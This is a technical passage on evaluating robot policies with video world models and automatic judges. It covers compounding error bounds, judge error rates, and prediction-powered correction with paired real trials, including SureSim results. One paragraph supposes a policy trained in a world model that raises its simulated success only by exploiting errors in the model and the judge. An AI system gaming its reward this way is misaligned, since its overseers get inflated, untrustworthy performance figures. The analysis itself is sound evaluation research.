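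The predicted success rate can be too high or too low. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three policies on three tasks, and both of its world models made the tasks look easier than they were. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the error was largest for weak policies, because existing world models generated successful endings for failed grasps. A line fitted to those models' results gives a predicted success rate of about 18% for a policy whose true rate is 10%. Further training reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, although the true outcomes came from a physics simulator instead of a robot.

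Some studies report very high correlations but test few policies. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* reports 0.95 across eight policies, though this is a company's claim about its own product. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six policies with 90 sessions each. The usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.74 to 0.99 for the first and 0.85 to nearly 1 for the second. The second study also fed its model the action sequence from each session, so the policies never had to react to generated images. This tests whether the model can predict the result of given actions, but an evaluation before deployment must also generate the actions.

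Agreement also varies with the task and the world model. *Physical Canvas* (2026) raised its average correlation over four tasks from 0.60 to 0.89 by adding supervision of the physical state, with large gains on two tasks and almost none on a third. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared six world models on two household tasks for a humanoid robot and found that accuracy on one task did not always carry over to the other. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) raised the correlation with real results by up to 0.45 by changing how its model compresses images.

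Realistic-looking video is a poor guide to which model to trust. Ma and colleagues studied seven world models on eight tasks. They joined 324,000 generated segments into complete runs, which people then scored. A run could look stable and follow the robot's actions but still show the wrong outcome. They found that staying faithful to the actions over a long run mattered more than short-term visual realism.

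### How one-step errors add up

Testing the model's accuracy one step at a time might let us calculate how wrong its estimated success rate could be. Suppose a run has H steps and ends in success or failure. Let V_t be the success rate when the real world produces the first t images and the model produces the rest. Then V_H is the real success rate V, and V₀ is the model's estimate V̂.

V_t and V_{t−1} differ only in the source of image t. Let ε_t be the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions of that image, averaged over the situations the policy reaches in the real world. A success rate lies between 0 and 1, so changing the source of one image can change it by at most ε_t. Adding up all H changes gives

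|V − V̂| ≤ ε₁ + … + ε_H,

which is Hε if every step has the same error ε.

| Steps | Possible error in the success rate if ε = 1% | Largest ε that guarantees an error below 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 0.5% |
| 40 | 40 points | 0.125% |
| 300 | 100 points (no information) | 0.017% |

If every step earned a reward, the bound would grow roughly with the square of H. Frauenknecht and colleagues' bound on model exploitation grows the same way without discounting.

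Errors can build up this way. If a real robot never drops an object but the simulated gripper has a 1% chance of dropping it at each step, a policy that always succeeds in reality succeeds in only about 37% of 100-step simulations. In the LIBERO experiment, the proportional shortfall was largest on the long tasks, which fits this explanation, although those tasks differ from the others in more than length.

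For video, the bound is almost always useless. Total variation treats a slightly wrong shade of tabletop as a complete error, so ε is close to 1 even for a good model. Pixel error is easier to measure, but it does not bound ε and can be small even when the gripper has missed the object by a few pixels. In tests by Quevedo and colleagues, three standard measures of image error correlated at only about 0.4 with people's judgements of whether a generated video matched the real one. ε_t is also averaged over the situations that the new policy reaches, so testing the model on the old policy's log does not measure it. Calibration does not carry over to a new policy for the same reason.

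### Errors of the automatic judge

A perfect world model would still give a wrong success rate if the judge misread its videos. Let t be the probability that the judge accepts a successful run and f the probability that it accepts a failed one. If the true success rate in the model is p, the judged rate is

tp + f(1 − p).

Quevedo and colleagues checked GPT-4o's judgments on videos with known outcomes. GPT-4o accepted about 95% of the successes from LIBERO and 81% of those from a real robot, and it rarely accepted a failure. If it accepted 81% of successes and 5% of failures, it would judge a policy that succeeds 60% of the time to succeed 51% of the time.

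If t and f are the same for all policies, the judge narrows the gaps between the policies' success rates but does not change their ranking. But t and f may differ between policies. Suppose a second policy succeeds only 50% of the time, but its failures often leave the object close to the target, so the judge accepts 25% of them. Its judged success rate is then 53%, higher than the better policy's.

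GPT-4o's results on real and simulated recordings may also not hold for generated video, in which Quevedo and colleagues saw an orange disappear and one object turn into another. *World-Gymnast* (2026) judges each run five times and takes the majority verdict. If each judgement were independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. But voting doesn't help if an artefact in the video misleads the judge every time.

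### Correcting the estimate with paired trials

A few real trials can correct the combined error of the world model and the judge, without anyone having to find its source. The engineers select scenes at random and run the policy in each one twice, on the robot and in the model. Let Y be the real result in a scene and f the simulated one. With n paired scenes and N further simulated ones, the estimate is

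average of f over the N scenes + average of (Y − f) over the n pairs.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. If all the scenes come from the same distribution, the second term cancels the model's average error in the first, so the estimate is right on average no matter how inaccurate the model is. The accompanying interval is for the policy's average success rate, not for the outcome of the next run.

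Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 100 other scenes, each run both in the model and on the robot, it succeeds 75 times in the model and 60 times on the robot. The estimate of its real success rate is 80% + (60% − 75%) = 65%. This is higher than the 60% measured on the robot because the policy also did worse in the model on the paired scenes than on the other 1,000, which suggests that the paired scenes were harder than average.

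The precision of the estimate depends on how often the model and the robot give different results in the same scene. Each difference Y − f is −1, 0 or 1. If only the model succeeds in 20 of the 100 pairs and only the robot in 5, the variance of the differences is 0.25 − 0.15² = 0.2275. The variance of the estimate is 0.2275/100 + 0.16/1,000, where 0.16 is the variance of a simulated result.

| Data | Only model succeeds | Only robot succeeds | Estimate | 95% margin |
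|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real trials alone | – | – | 60% | ±9.6 points |
| With the model | 20 | 5 | 65% | ±9.7 points |
| With the model | 16 | 1 | 65% | ±7.9 points |

In the second row, the 1,000 simulated runs do not improve precision. In the third row, the 100 paired trials give the same precision as 147 real trials alone. Unlimited simulation would reduce the margins only to 9.3 and 7.5 points, because the uncertainty about the correction depends on the number of paired trials.

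With plenty of simulation, the model helps only if Y − f varies less than Y. If real and simulated results have equal variance, their correlation must exceed 0.5. This correlation is measured across scenes for one policy, whereas most of the video studies report correlation across policies. A world model could reproduce the success rates of eight policies exactly even if its simulated failures occur in different scenes from the robot's real ones.

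Even a perfect model can fail to make an evaluation more precise. Suppose a robot succeeds 60% of the time in every scene, and its failures come from chance events such as a slipping grip. A real run and a perfectly simulated run of the same scene will disagree 48% of the time, and the differences between them will have twice the variance of the real results. Averaging many simulated runs per scene removes the extra variance, but the estimate is still no more precise than one from the real trials alone.

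The engineers can limit the damage from a weakly correlated model by multiplying its results by a factor below 1 in both terms. In the second row, the best factor is about 0.49, which gives an estimate of 62% with a margin of 8.6 points, but estimating the factor from the same pairs makes the margin less reliable. Small samples cause a related problem. If all 100 pairs agree, the formula gives a correction of exactly zero with no uncertainty, although the true disagreement rate could still be about 3%.

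### Real trials saved by SureSim

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up and places objects. Their method, SureSim, uses intervals that are valid for any sample size if the scenes are drawn independently from one distribution. It uses a physics simulator, which they suggest video world models could replace in the future.

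The researchers made 3D models of about 120 real objects, each from a photograph. They tested how well one policy, trained only to move a tomato onto a plate, handled other objects. They scored each real run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp, and averaged five runs per object. To reduce chance differences, they matched each real starting position with 20 slightly shifted simulated ones and averaged the results. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72.

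With 60 paired objects and 700 further simulations, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The researchers calculated that this saved over 25% of the real trials needed to get an equally narrow interval without simulation. For π₀, a general-purpose policy adapted to the task, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and SureSim saved no real trials. Running up to 50,000 simulations did not narrow the interval beyond the limit set by the 60 pairs.

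These savings are modest, and they required a simulation that closely resembled the robot's setup. The extra simulations used objects from a public library instead of the real collection. Badithela and colleagues removed objects with no real counterpart, but the theorem requires both sets to come from the same distribution. If the library objects were 5 points harder on average, the estimate would be about 5 points too low, and the paired trials would not reveal this error.

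They checked coverage by using one simulator setting in place of the real world and another as the model. They also tried control variates, a related method that adjusts for the estimated correlation, but its coverage appeared to worsen as the number of simulations grew. This is a risk of estimating an adjustment from a small set of pairs.

### Where the correction stops applying

Paired trials measure the gap between model and robot for one policy, one robot and one distribution of scenes. A correction measured on grapes and lunch boxes may be wrong for glassware. Choromanski and colleagues tested changed scenes by editing the first image and then building similar scenes in reality. For their best policy, the model correctly predicted that new objects would lower the success rate most, followed by a new background and then by distracting toys. The correlation over the four conditions tested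 was 0.86, but four unrelated pairs of numbers would reach that value about one time in 14. The predicted success rates were again too low, so an engineer would need new paired trials to learn the actual rates.

A hardware change is harder to notice because nothing changes inside the model. If the gripper's rubber pads wear out and real success falls from 60% to 40%, the simulated runs still succeed 80% of the time, and the old correction still adjusts that to 65%. Only new trials on the worn gripper would show the drop.

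The correction can also fail when someone uses the model to improve the policy. *World-Gymnast* trains a policy by reinforcement learning in a world model, with a vision-language model's judgement as the reward. Such training can improve the policy's real skill, but it also encourages the policy to exploit errors in the model and the judge. Suppose training raises simulated success from 80% to 95% only by exploiting such errors. Applying the old correction of −15 points then gives an estimate of 80%, but the robot still succeeds about 65% of the time. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also notes that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that exploits its artefacts.

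*World-Gymnast* also tests its policies on real robot arms, and paired trials run after training would provide a valid new correction. If engineers use the same trials to pick the best of eight policies, they need a 99.4% interval for each policy instead of a 95% one, by the union bound.

The correction accounts for the judge's mistakes only if people, or some other reliable method, score the real runs. If the automatic judge scores both runs in every pair, the estimate converges on the rate at which the judge would accept real runs. If the judge accepts 81% of successes and 5% of failures, a robot that succeeds 60% of the time would get an estimate of 51%, and more trials would only narrow the interval around 51%.

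A world model can help find dangerous behaviour even when its estimates of success rates are wrong. Choromanski and colleagues used one to generate scenes with hazards and looked for unsafe actions. In one scene, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. They reproduced both failures with real props. A failure confirmed this way is evidence that the policy is unsafe, however poorly calibrated the model is, but if a search finds no failures, the reason may only be that the model does not generate them.
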